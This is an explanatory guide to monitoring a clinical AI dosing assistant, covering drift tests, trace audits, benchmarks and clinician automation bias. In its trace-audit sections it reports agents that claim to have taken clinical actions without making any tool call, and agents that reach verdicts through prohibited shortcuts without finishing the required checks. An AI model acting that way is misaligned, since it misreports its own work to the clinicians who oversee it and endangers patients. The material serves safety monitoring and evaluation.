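The College gives a hypothetical case of a child with bleeding inside the skull. An emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but the tool is approved only for adults. The child's scan stays where it is on the list, and the report comes several hours late. The radiographer notices the abnormality but does not raise it, assuming the tool will flag it.

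Adults' and children's scans shared one list, so a scan that the tool could not assess looked the same as one it had assessed and found normal. This would have happened however accurate the tool was. In the example, the department keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list. This fix is sound because it does not depend on anyone remembering the tool's limits. Those limits can also be hard to find out. The College cites a review in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

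The heart-failure assistant needs the same kind of rule, applied before its first tool call. It might accept only adults with a confirmed diagnosis who are not on dialysis, and refer all other patients to a named clinician with a visible note that no draft exists.

A rule based on recorded age fails if the age is missing or wrong, so checking the image itself is a useful backup. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* uses control charts for this check. Its method distinguished chest X-rays from other X-rays, and children's chest X-rays from adults'.

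### Completeness, identity and dates

The next rules establish whether the inputs belong together and are recent enough. The limits below are assumptions for illustration.

| Input | Requirement | If the case fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hospital number and date of birth agree in the X-ray file, notes and results | Stop and report the mismatch |
| Weight | No more than 7 days old | Ask the clinic to weigh the patient |
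| Kidney function and potassium | No more than 14 days old, and taken since the last dose change | Request a blood test and withhold the draft |
| Chest X-ray | No more than 90 days old, and taken since the last admission | Draft without it and display a warning |
| All numbers | A stated unit and a plausible value | Stop and show the original entry |

A result's age alone is a poor test of whether it is current. A kidney result from ten days ago is recent, but it cannot show how the kidneys responded to a dose increase five days ago.

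Relying on the model to handle missing information is risky. *IMCBench* (2026) tested models in conversations with simulated patients about medical images. Removing the patient's history, medicines and background from the prompt lowered the average safety score by 0.23 on a five-point scale. The drop is modest, but the models could have recovered some of the missing information by asking the simulated patients.

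### Testing one input for drift

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source, such as X-rays from the three months before launch and X-rays from this month. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions of a single number, such as age or potassium. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test where rare values matter, which suits potassium because the dangerous results are at the extremes. A chi-squared test compares the counts for categories, such as scanner model.

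An image or a clinic note is not a single number, so the hospital first turns it into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces to summarise it. Similar images get similar lists. The usual test on embeddings is *maximum mean discrepancy*, which works as follows:

1. Score the similarity of any two embeddings, from 1 for identical to nearly 0 for very different.
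2. Find the average similarity within the old set, within the new set, and between the sets.
3. Add the two within-set averages and subtract twice the between-set average.
4. Shuffle all the cases into two random groups, recalculate, and repeat 999 times.

Suppose the averages are 0.60 within the old set, 0.62 within the new set and 0.55 between them. The result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. If only 4 of the 999 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005, which means a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed.

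The same procedure works for notes. A redesigned template would probably trigger it in the first week, but a harmless new heading would too. The share of cases in which no weight is found is a better signal of a template problem, because staff can also see from it what to repair.

Sample size strongly affects these tests. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario and artificially raised the share of male patients. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. The heart-failure assistant would take ten weeks to collect 4,000 cases.

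Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. A hospital should chart the size of the difference and its uncertainty range, not just the p-value.

### Combining images, metadata and outputs

Several teams have merged such tests into one score. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combined the metadata stored with each X-ray (such as the patient's age and the scanner settings), an embedding of the image, and the model's predicted probabilities. It measured how much each differed from a reference period and gave more weight to measures that had tracked accuracy in the past.

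To test the score, Soin and colleagues simulated a broken filter that let side-view X-rays through to a model trained only on frontal ones. The model's area under the curve fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 once only side views remained. The combined score dropped at both points. It also dropped more than accuracy did when they added children's X-rays without metadata. They consider that alarm justified because such models are rarely approved for children. But a score calculated over a month of X-rays would not reveal a single child's X-ray, so it cannot replace the eligibility rule.

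These faults were staged, and real changes are less clear-cut. Kore and colleagues tested whether monitoring could detect the arrival of COVID-19. A combined test on images and outputs detected the change after a delay, while the average area under the curve barely changed. In their artificial tests, the outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination, which is useful for a hospital that cannot compute image embeddings.

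Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a successor to CheXstray on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They set the alarm limit in advance. The drift score produced no false alarm before Massachusetts declared an emergency on March 10, 2020, but only about ten weeks of that period came after the reference data, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms over a year. The score crossed the limit about 27 days after the declaration. The delay occurred mainly because each reading covered the previous 30 days.

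The relationship between the alarm and the model's accuracy depended on the finding. The table gives the share of readings in which the model's area under the curve stayed within its normal range.

| Finding | Score below the alarm limit | Score above it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 100% | 89% |

Heart-size readings got worse as the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. That view makes the heart look larger. A heart-failure clinic that received this alarm would have good reason to distrust the assistant's heart-size readings, but much less reason to distrust its fluid readings. The metadata would help the clinic find the cause, which it could not see from a single combined score.

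After March 2020 the score never returned to normal. Merkow and colleagues reset it against a later reference period. Such a reset is reasonable only after an audit has shown that the model still works on the new data, because otherwise any fault becomes part of the new reference.

Combined scores of this kind add up separate comparisons and do not check whether the inputs for each patient match. If an interface fault attached every X-ray to the wrong patient, the month's films, notes and laboratory results would each look the same as before. Joining each patient's image and note embeddings and testing the pairs could detect this in principle, but longer embeddings require more cases. Two simpler checks are counting mismatches in identity, age or sex, and tracking how often the assistant's reading of fluid contradicts the radiologist's report.

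### Data change and performance loss

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should test separately for a change in data and a loss of performance. The first test starts from the assumption that old and new data have the same distribution, and the second from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than a margin the hospital chose in advance. If the assistant normally gets 98% of drafts right and the margin is two percentage points, the second test should raise an alarm only on good evidence that fewer than 96% are right.

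An experiment in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) strongly supports the separation. The researchers altered the internal embeddings of two chest X-ray models only in directions that the models' final layer does not use. All 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, so the change could not affect any patient. A test on the embeddings still detected the change and raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

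Badea and colleagues then distorted the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and altered brightness. The embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Changes in the output probabilities best predicted how much the accuracy of those probabilities would worsen, while the embedding signals did no better than guessing the average. However, an embedding signal best predicted changes in the models' ability to rank patients. The distortions were artificial and both models had missed the team's own quality standard, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a hospital. The finding that detecting a change is different from detecting harm to performance is firmer, because it also appeared in two better models.

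Staff should therefore check the scanner or the record interface after an embedding alarm, and review recent drafts after an output alarm. Neither alarm alone justifies switching the assistant off.

Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence in which a detected data change triggers the performance test. This saves labelling effort, but a clinic should not rely on it alone. If a new guideline lowers the recommended dose, drafts that give the old dose become wrong even though the patients and their results are the same as before. Only the regular audit of random drafts would reveal the error.

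### Outputs, site by site

Suppose the assistant serves four clinics with 100 cases a week each, and normally proposes a higher dose in 30% of cases. A new template at one clinic hides patients' recent weights, and the rate there rises to 50%. Across all four clinics, the rate rises only to 35%, about 2.2 standard errors above normal, which would not trigger an alarm set at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the affected clinic alone, the rise is about 4.4 standard errors, which would trigger the alarm.

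Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared pooled and separate monitoring in a simulation with four data sources. Pooled monitoring detected 55% of the batches with artificial drift, while monitoring each site against its own history detected 86%. Site-specific monitoring also raised false alarms in about 14% of normal batches, compared with 7% for pooled monitoring. On the F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms, site-specific monitoring scored 0.77 and pooled monitoring 0.67. The direction of this difference agrees with the arithmetic, but its size is uncertain because there were only 300 test cases and results varied widely between runs.

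Monitoring remains difficult at small sites. At a clinic with ten cases a week, a rise from 30% to 50% means two extra patients, which often happens by chance. Even a large screening study can have too few cases. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* included 22,673 screenings but only 115 screen-detected cancers, split among three makes of machine.

### Thirty signals and their false alarms

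A hospital that follows all this advice will soon have dozens of charts. Suppose it watches 30 independent signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. The chance of no false alarms in a week is 0.99^30, or 74%, so there will be at least one in 26% of weeks. If each of the four clinics has its own 30 signals, that rises to 70%.

With 30 signals, staff would receive about 16 false alarms a year. If three real faults occurred that year and the system caught them all, more than four in five alarms would still be false. In practice, signals are often linked, since a new scanner can shift ten of them at once. This groups the false alarms into fewer weeks but does not reduce their total.

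The simplest correction divides the 1% by 30, so that each signal needs a p-value below about 0.0003. False alarms then occur in only about 1% of weeks, but a change has to be much larger to raise an alarm. The test also needs at least 2,999 shuffles. With 999, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001, so the test would never raise an alarm, even if every X-ray came from a different hospital.

Waiting for two alarms in a row works well for weekly counts that don't overlap, but it does little for a score based on the last 30 days, because most of the data is the same from one week to the next. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across many ongoing tests, though a hospital would need a statistician to run them.

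A clinic can do much of this by deciding which signals need an immediate response. It might choose missing weights, the share of drafts that raise the dose, and disagreement with the radiologist. If each has a 1% weekly false alarm rate, the three together would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. Staff could review the other 27 signals at a monthly meeting or when one of the three raises an alarm. Identity mismatches are handled separately because a single one is enough reason to act.

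### Testing whether the model uses the image

If the assistant has not used X-rays since launch, a drift test won't reveal it, because the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. The hospital has to alter the X-rays deliberately and check whether the answers change.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one version and reversed in the other. A system that uses the image should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

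One medical model answered yes to every question, regardless of the image. Another system changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the finding was reversed and 13.6% when it was not, a gap of 1.4 points, so its answers barely depended on the finding. Four systems used the image, with gaps of 23 to 42 points, but left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged after a reversal.

Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this. A language model that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that did. On a subset in which every patient had the finding, the same model scored 91.8% by nearly always answering yes. The systems' stated confidence did not reveal the problem either, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the film than when it did not.

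When text and image conflict, models tend to follow the text. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), conflicting text cut the accuracy of every model tested, including leading commercial ones, to between 17% and 34%, which is worse than chance. Reversing the image made little difference to most models' accuracy, and one medical model fell only from 76% to 72%. For the heart-failure assistant, an old phrase such as "lungs clear", copied from visit to visit, could outweigh a new X-ray that shows fluid.

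Removing the image is an easier test but a less exact one. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered accuracy by about 25% and the quality of the models' reasoning by 30% to 51%, so some answers stayed correct without sound reasoning to support them. But a model may refuse to answer without an image, or answer "no" to every question, and neither response shows how it uses a real image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models with similar scores performed very differently once the images were removed, so the hospital has to test the product it uses.

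It could do so with 60 past cases in a test copy of the record. A radiologist should confirm that the X-ray shows fluid in exactly half of them, so that always giving the same answer scores no better than chance. The notes should not mention the X-ray result.

| Version of each case | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, run twice | Give the same reading and dose both times |
| Another patient's X-ray with the same finding | Keep its reading |
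| Another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding | Change its reading, or warn that the film and the record conflict |
| X-ray replaced with a blank image | State that no usable film is available |
| Weight and kidney results dated 60 days earlier | Withhold the draft |
| A sentence in the note that contradicts the X-ray | Point out the conflict |

*PSF-Med* (2026) describes simple ways to make the blank and swapped images, such as using a plain white square or random noise. Staff must give each swapped image the original patient's identifiers, or the identity check will stop the case before the model receives it. Staff should test that check separately by leaving the wrong identifiers on a swapped image.

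Seven runs for each of the 60 cases make 420 runs, about an ordinary week's work for the assistant. Suppose it reads 50 of the 60 unchanged films correctly. Of those 50 readings, it changes 5 (10%) when the film is swapped for one with the same finding and 20 (40%) when the film is swapped for one with the opposite finding. The gap of 30 percentage points would put it among the systems that use the image. But in the other 30 opposite-finding swaps, it keeps a reading that no longer matches the film. Each of these is a failure that someone should trace, unless the assistant warned of a conflict.

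With only 50 readings, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The set is large enough to detect an assistant that ignores X-rays, but too small to detect a slight decline after a model update. The cases also become outdated, so the clinic should replace some each year and keep enough of the old ones for comparison.

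## Recording and auditing the steps an agent takes

Checks on an agent's inputs and drafts miss the dozen or so tool calls in between. The agent can make a mistake in those calls and still produce a draft that looks correct, or even is correct.

An agent can copy a diagnosis code correctly and still put it in the wrong patient's chart. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, researchers told agents to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records, and let them enter "UNKNOWN" when unsure. Each batch held ten visits by one patient. When the researchers replaced one header with another patient's, an agent using GPT-4.1 flagged the visit in 17.4% of runs. It never flagged a one-digit change in the record number. The models tested are now old, but an auditor who only compared each copied code with its header would miss this kind of error, because the two would match.

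A harmless-looking note can also accompany a wrong order. Suppose the heart-failure assistant writes "furosemide increased to 80 mg daily" but drafts an order for 80 mg twice a day. A reviewer who reads only the note will miss the error. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in the two agents it examined most closely. When these agents failed at the action stage, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never created the order.

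*CliniCARE-Bench* measures how often AI systems reach a right answer through a bad investigation. Clinicians listed prohibited shortcuts for each of its 25 types of record audit. Sixteen systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of 750 cases. Counting only the right verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut lowers the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. In one case, a confused patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. Seven systems ruled out that infection anyway. Three others correctly answered that the data were insufficient, but completed none of the required checks. GPT-5.5, one of the systems tested, also graded the investigations. Its score dropped the least, so its result deserves some doubt.

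### How step errors accumulate

If each of 12 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 succeed in 0.99^12, or 89%, of cases. At 99.5% per step, all 12 succeed in 94%. With 400 cases a week, the assistant would have at least one failed step in about 45 cases at 99% and 23 at 99.5%. Only eight of its drafts contain a serious error, so an audit of drafts would miss most failed steps. A failed search for an old X-ray, for example, rarely changes the dose.

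Baydili and colleagues warn that an early error, such as misidentifying the patient, can spoil all the later steps, so failures at different steps are not independent. If failures always clustered this way, 99% reliability per step would mean four completely wrong cases a week instead of 45 cases with one fault each. A hospital cannot tell from a supplier's figure for reliability per call which of these patterns it will get.

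Repeated runs of an agent on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the PhysicianBench tasks in a single run and 28% in all three of its runs. If every task had the same chance of success, the second figure would be about 10%. It is higher because the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. *CliniCARE-Bench* describes its systems as "stably wrong, not randomly wrong". Running the assistant twice and comparing the drafts would therefore miss many errors.

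An agent can sometimes recover from a failed step, for example by searching again under another name when the first search returns nothing. If the assistant noticed and repaired half of its failed steps, its effective per-step reliability would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and the number of affected cases would fall from 45 to 23.

### When a tool fails

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recover from faults introduced into tasks in a simulated health record. The faults included a changed interface, a temporary outage, stale data, another patient's data, conflicting sources, and a write with an unclear outcome. The agents failed in 32% to 68% of runs with a fault, on tasks they could otherwise solve. All the models were small and open, so larger commercial ones may well do better.

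A write with an unclear outcome is the most dangerous of these for an ordering agent. Suppose the ordering system times out and returns the same error message whether or not it saved the assistant's draft order for a diuretic. Trying again could create a duplicate order, but giving up could leave the patient without one. In 60 trials in which the first write had succeeded, one model with a simple retry rule created 51 duplicates.

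MedGuard, the team's software layer between agent and tools, handles the problem as follows:

1. Before writing, search for orders that match the new one.
2. If the response is unclear, search again.
3. If exactly one new match has appeared, treat the write as complete.
4. If there is no new match, try once more.
5. If there are several, or the search fails, leave the outcome unresolved.

None of the nine model set-ups created a duplicate in these trials with MedGuard. However, the method assumes that a new order is visible immediately and that nobody else is writing orders for the patient. When the researchers briefly hid the stored order from the second search, all four models they tested failed all 60 trials. A hospital could avoid relying on these assumptions if its ordering system required a unique number with each request and rejected a second order with the same number.

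### What a trace must hold

An investigator cannot rely on rerunning a case to find out what an agent did, because the same inputs can lead to different orders. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs, using two small models at two randomness settings. With the larger model at the higher randomness setting, 43 tasks led to at least one order, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of these, the difference was in a medical code, a recorded value or a dose. Turning randomness off made the output repeatable on a private machine, but not always on one that was handling other requests at the same time.

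The trace therefore has to be complete enough for someone to reconstruct the case without running it again.

| What to record | For the heart-failure assistant |
|---|---|
| Versions | Foundation model and its settings, prompt, each tool, and the dosing protocol |
| Start of the run | Who or what started it, for which patient, and any memory it loaded |
| Each call | Time, tool, full arguments, and whether it was a retry |
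| Each result | The text as the model received it, including errors and empty results |
| State of the data | When each value was measured and entered, and when the agent read it |
| Checks | Which rules ran, on what values, and whether anyone overrode them |
| Approval | Who signed, when, what the screen showed, and what they edited |
| Action | The order as the ordering system stored it, the order it replaced, and how to restore that order |

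Results need particular care because the model may not receive everything the record system sends. Bellibatlu and colleagues cut long responses from the record system to 6,000 characters to fit the models' input limits. If the assistant's software did the same, a kidney result near the end of a response might never reach the model, even though the record system's log would show it as sent.

The trace must also separate the action the agent proposed from the action the system carried out. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one order to two addresses on the same record server, which created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark would have returned a success result to the agent in both cases. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) separates proposed actions, actual effects and graders' judgements for this reason.

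An agent can leave a complete trace without working carefully. In Tang and Wang's evaluation on physician tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 out of 1 for how well a reader could reconstruct its runs, but only 0.46 for verifying key facts and confirming that its actions had taken effect.

Some ways of reversing an agent's action are also available only for a limited time. For example, staff can cancel a diuretic order until the pharmacy dispenses it. After that, someone has to phone the patient, so the trace should link to the dispensing record.

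### Storage, privacy and retention

Text takes little storage space. Assuming each trace holds one megabyte of text, the assistant generates about 21 gigabytes a year. X-rays are much larger, so instead of the image, the trace can hold its archive number and a *checksum*, a short code computed from the file that reveals any later change. A similar reference works for laboratory results only if the record system can show exactly what it held at a given minute. Otherwise the trace should hold a copy of the values, because a laboratory may correct a result after the agent has read it.

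Those copies amount to a second medical record, so they need the same access limits as the first and a log of who opens them. An engineer investigating failed calls can usually work from a version without identifiers, but anyone auditing wrong-patient errors needs the originals. A trace may also contain another patient's results if a search went wrong, and staff must check for this before releasing the trace to the patient it is filed under.

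Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can be audited only if the run record keeps what the environment returned. Removing all patient data from the record would therefore prevent the audit.

The hospital's retention schedule must cover traces from drafts and test runs as well as signed orders. Traces for signed orders should last as long as the orders themselves. The hospital could keep traces of rejected or rewritten drafts for perhaps two years, since they show how the assistant fails. It can delete traces from test runs once the next version has passed its evaluation. Staff should be able to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, and the supplier should follow the same schedule for its copies.

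### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

The reasoning shown beside a draft order comes from the same model as the order and may describe things that never happened. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found agents that claimed to have taken clinical actions without making any corresponding tool call. CliniCARE-Bench gives credit for a step described in the report only if it can be confirmed in the log.

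An assistant's explanation can match every tool call it made and still misstate why it chose a dose. If the assistant writes that it raised the dose because the patient had gained three kilograms, staff can check this by rerunning the case several times in a test copy of the record with the weight gain removed. If the dose still rises every time, the weight gain was not the deciding factor.

The trace records what the model received and did, but not how the inputs led to the actions. In the liver case, one system recognised that the missing test needed follow-up but still returned a firm verdict. An auditor can see from the log that the failure occurred at the last step, but not why it occurred.

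### Auditing one trace

A clinician who knows heart failure and an engineer who knows the record system can audit a trace together in perhaps 20 minutes:

1. Confirm that the trace is complete and that its final order matches the one in the ordering system.
2. Hide the draft and its explanation. The clinician works out a dose from the record as it stood at the time.
3. Check the patient's identity in every call and every result.
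4. Go through the calls in order. For each one, ask whether the tool and arguments were right, whether the result was current, and whether the agent used it correctly.
5. Confirm that every required check ran before the write, and on the right values.
6. Find the earliest error, classify it, and mark the later errors that follow from it as consequences.
7. Correct that step in a test copy and rerun the case several times. If the dose is still wrong, look for a second cause.
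8. Search other traces for the same pattern.

The auditors need shared definitions, or they will classify the same error differently.

| Error | Example | Where to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieval | A correct request returns another patient's note, or the agent never looks for a recent weight | Record search, identity rule, list of required searches |
| Misread result | The agent takes a drug that a doctor has stopped for a current one | Prompt, model, or layout of the result |
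| Wrong tool | The agent estimates kidney function itself instead of calling the calculator | Tool descriptions, or a rule that requires the calculator |
| Wrong argument | A weight in pounds goes into a field for kilograms | Validation inside the tool |
| Skipped check | The interaction checker never runs, or runs on an old medicine list | A fixed rule outside the model |
| Action outside scope | The agent also changes the patient's potassium tablets | Permissions in the ordering system |
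| Wrong judgement | All the data are right and current, but the dose is not | Protocol, model, or intended use |

Wrong judgement belongs on the list because the other categories cover only faults in a tool or its use. Liu and colleagues tested 12 agents, and clinical reasoning accounted for half of all failed checkpoints. The two agents they examined in detail rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

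Suppose the assistant drafts a dose increase from 40 to 80 mg for a patient whose kidney function has worsened, when the clinician would have kept the dose at 40 mg. The patient's creatinine has risen from 1.2 to 1.9 mg/dL. The trace shows that the agent's sixth call retrieves five laboratory results, oldest first, so the agent never receives the newest value. The calculator correctly computes kidney function from 1.2, and the protocol permits an increase at that level of function. The hospital's rule against using old results does not stop the draft, because it checks the date of the search instead of the date of the blood test.

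The earliest error is a wrong argument. The calculator's result and the dose were wrong because of it, so counting them separately would count one error three times. Skipping the date rule is a second, independent failure, in the skipped-check category. An audit of the draft alone would have recorded "dose too high", and the hospital might have asked the supplier to adjust the dosing, which was working correctly.

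To score such a trace, CliniCARE-Bench has clinicians give each required step and each prohibited shortcut a weight of 1 or 2. The score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the points available for required steps, with a minimum of zero. If the assistant's required steps were worth eight points and it missed only the current kidney result, worth two, it would score 75%. That is far too high for a draft that could injure someone, so one dangerous omission should fail the trace. The score is still useful for comparing versions.

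Tang and Wang tested whether automated process scores can locate a fault. They planted single faults in clean traces and took the dimension whose score fell most as the diagnosis. The diagnosis was right 76% of the time on average across seven kinds of fault, but only 46% when the evidence was missing or belonged to the wrong patient, so a person should check patient identity directly.

The clinic should audit the trace of every draft that fails review, plus some traces from drafts that pass. If one in 16 sound drafts came from a defective run, roughly the lowest rate in CliniCARE-Bench, ten traces from passing drafts each week would include at least one defective run in about half of weeks.

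### Measures for many traces

Software can count some things across all 400 traces. The normal values here are assumptions for illustration.

| Measure | Normal week | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failures (errors and timeouts) | 48 of 4,800 calls | An outage or a changed interface |
| Retries (same tool, same arguments) | 60 | The agent is stuck, or a source is slow; a repeated write needs attention that day |
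| Escalations (cases handed over without a draft) | 24 of 400 | A rise suggests missing data; a fall suggests guessing |
| Reversals (signed orders cancelled or changed within 48 hours) | 6 | Errors that the signing doctor missed |
| Steps per task | Median 12; longest 5% above 20 | A rise suggests loops; a fall suggests skipped searches |

A low escalation rate may reflect overconfidence rather than competence. In CliniCARE-Bench, all 16 systems erred towards giving a firm verdict. They gave one in 21% to 55% of the cases that could not be decided from the record, and withheld one in only 7% to 17% of the cases that could. The clinic should therefore also measure how often the agent escalates cases that need it, such as those with no recent kidney result.

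Step counts are just as ambiguous. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 each averaged about 42 tool calls per task, but GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks and Kimi-K2.6 only 17%. Step counts are more useful for comparing the assistant's current behavior with its past behavior.

Staff should read any safety metric alongside the number of completed tasks. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, MedGuard reduced one model's prohibited record changes from 12 to zero in 435 trials that required an action. Across all 732 trials, successes fell from 481 to 297. The researchers traced lost successes to MedGuard replacing detailed error messages with a generic one. The model then kept repeating invalid requests and never wrote the order.

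### How agents perform on health-record tasks

MedAgentBench, the first widely used test of this kind, has 300 tasks written by doctors and 100 realistic patient profiles. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that the best early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, succeeded at 70%. A second version gave agents better instructions, a memory and simpler tools, and GPT-4.1 reached 91%, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. The second version also added 300 multi-step tasks (*Medmarks*, 2026). Most of the original tasks need only one or two actions, and the benchmark only checks the orders an agent tried to send, without carrying them out.

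PhysicianBench is much closer to the heart-failure assistant's work. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. Each task takes an average of 27 tool calls. The agent searches a real, de-identified record, creates orders and writes a note, and graders then inspect the record itself. The benchmark's 670 checkpoints show which stage of a task failed.

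| Agent | Tasks completed in one run | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 6% |

These results date from May 2026 and probably understate what a new product can do, because stronger models have appeared since. The gap between results from one run and from three matters more to a hospital than the ranking, because the same patient needs to get the same safe order every time.

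The software around the model also affects the score. Tang and Wang ran the same 100 tasks and estimated that GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once in three attempts on 38% of them, compared with 57% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Adding their own layer of checks and recovery raised the figure to 45%. Similar layers helped in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and setting they tried. A foundation model's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a product built on that model will perform.

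Newer benchmarks are larger. *MedUIGym* (2026) combines 150,505 tasks from 17 sources. For clinical actions, it checks whether the requested order or note appears in the record. A hospital still needs its own set of past cases, because no public benchmark includes the hospital's note templates or dosing protocol.

### Memory, tool versions and workload

An agent can change even if its foundation model does not, but there is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 were mainly about behaviour over time.

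*Memory* means notes that an agent saves in one run and reads in a later one. Suppose the agent saves "tolerates 80 mg well" in March, and the patient's kidneys fail in May. The note could influence every later draft, and the agent might save its own conclusion again as new evidence. Each saved item should include its source and an expiry date. Staff can also rerun a sample of cases with the memory emptied. If the doses change, someone should check which version was right.

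*Tool versions* change when the hospital or a supplier updates other software. In one fault that Zhan and colleagues describe, the record server stopped accepting "patient" as a search term and required "subject" instead. The agent can see the resulting error, and staff can count it. A change that produces no error is worse. For example, a calculator might adopt a new formula for kidney function and return a slightly different number in the same format. The clinic can check for such changes by sending each tool a few fixed requests with known answers every morning, before the first patient's case.

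Workload affects accuracy as well as speed. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks in a batch to 16.6% with 80. Accuracy was higher when each task was assigned to a separate agent, but it still fell from 90.6% to 65.3%.

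*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on managing a whole simulated shift in an emergency department. The agents usually reached the right diagnosis but failed to complete the critical actions fully and on time, and they drifted from their instructions during the shift.

The heart-failure assistant handles one patient per run. If its supplier began grouping 20 patients into each run to save money, the doctors would see no change on their screens. The trace should therefore record how many cases shared a run and how much text the model had already processed, and the clinic should compare error rates between smaller and larger runs.

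## How well clinicians catch AI errors

The heart-failure assistant's drafts take effect only when a doctor signs them, so the harm from its eight serious errors a week depends on how many doctors catch. If they catch nine in ten, about 40 dangerous orders a year take effect, compared with about 200 if they catch half. No one has measured the catch rate for a product like this one. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians worked with AI output that the researchers knew to be wrong.

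### Experiments with known errors

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of such studies, gives the results.

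| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient depended on the answers. But the experiment shows that long experience gives only partial protection. Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with and without the AI.

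In a similar test in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. Half the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three faulty cases, the drop averaged about 28 points per case.

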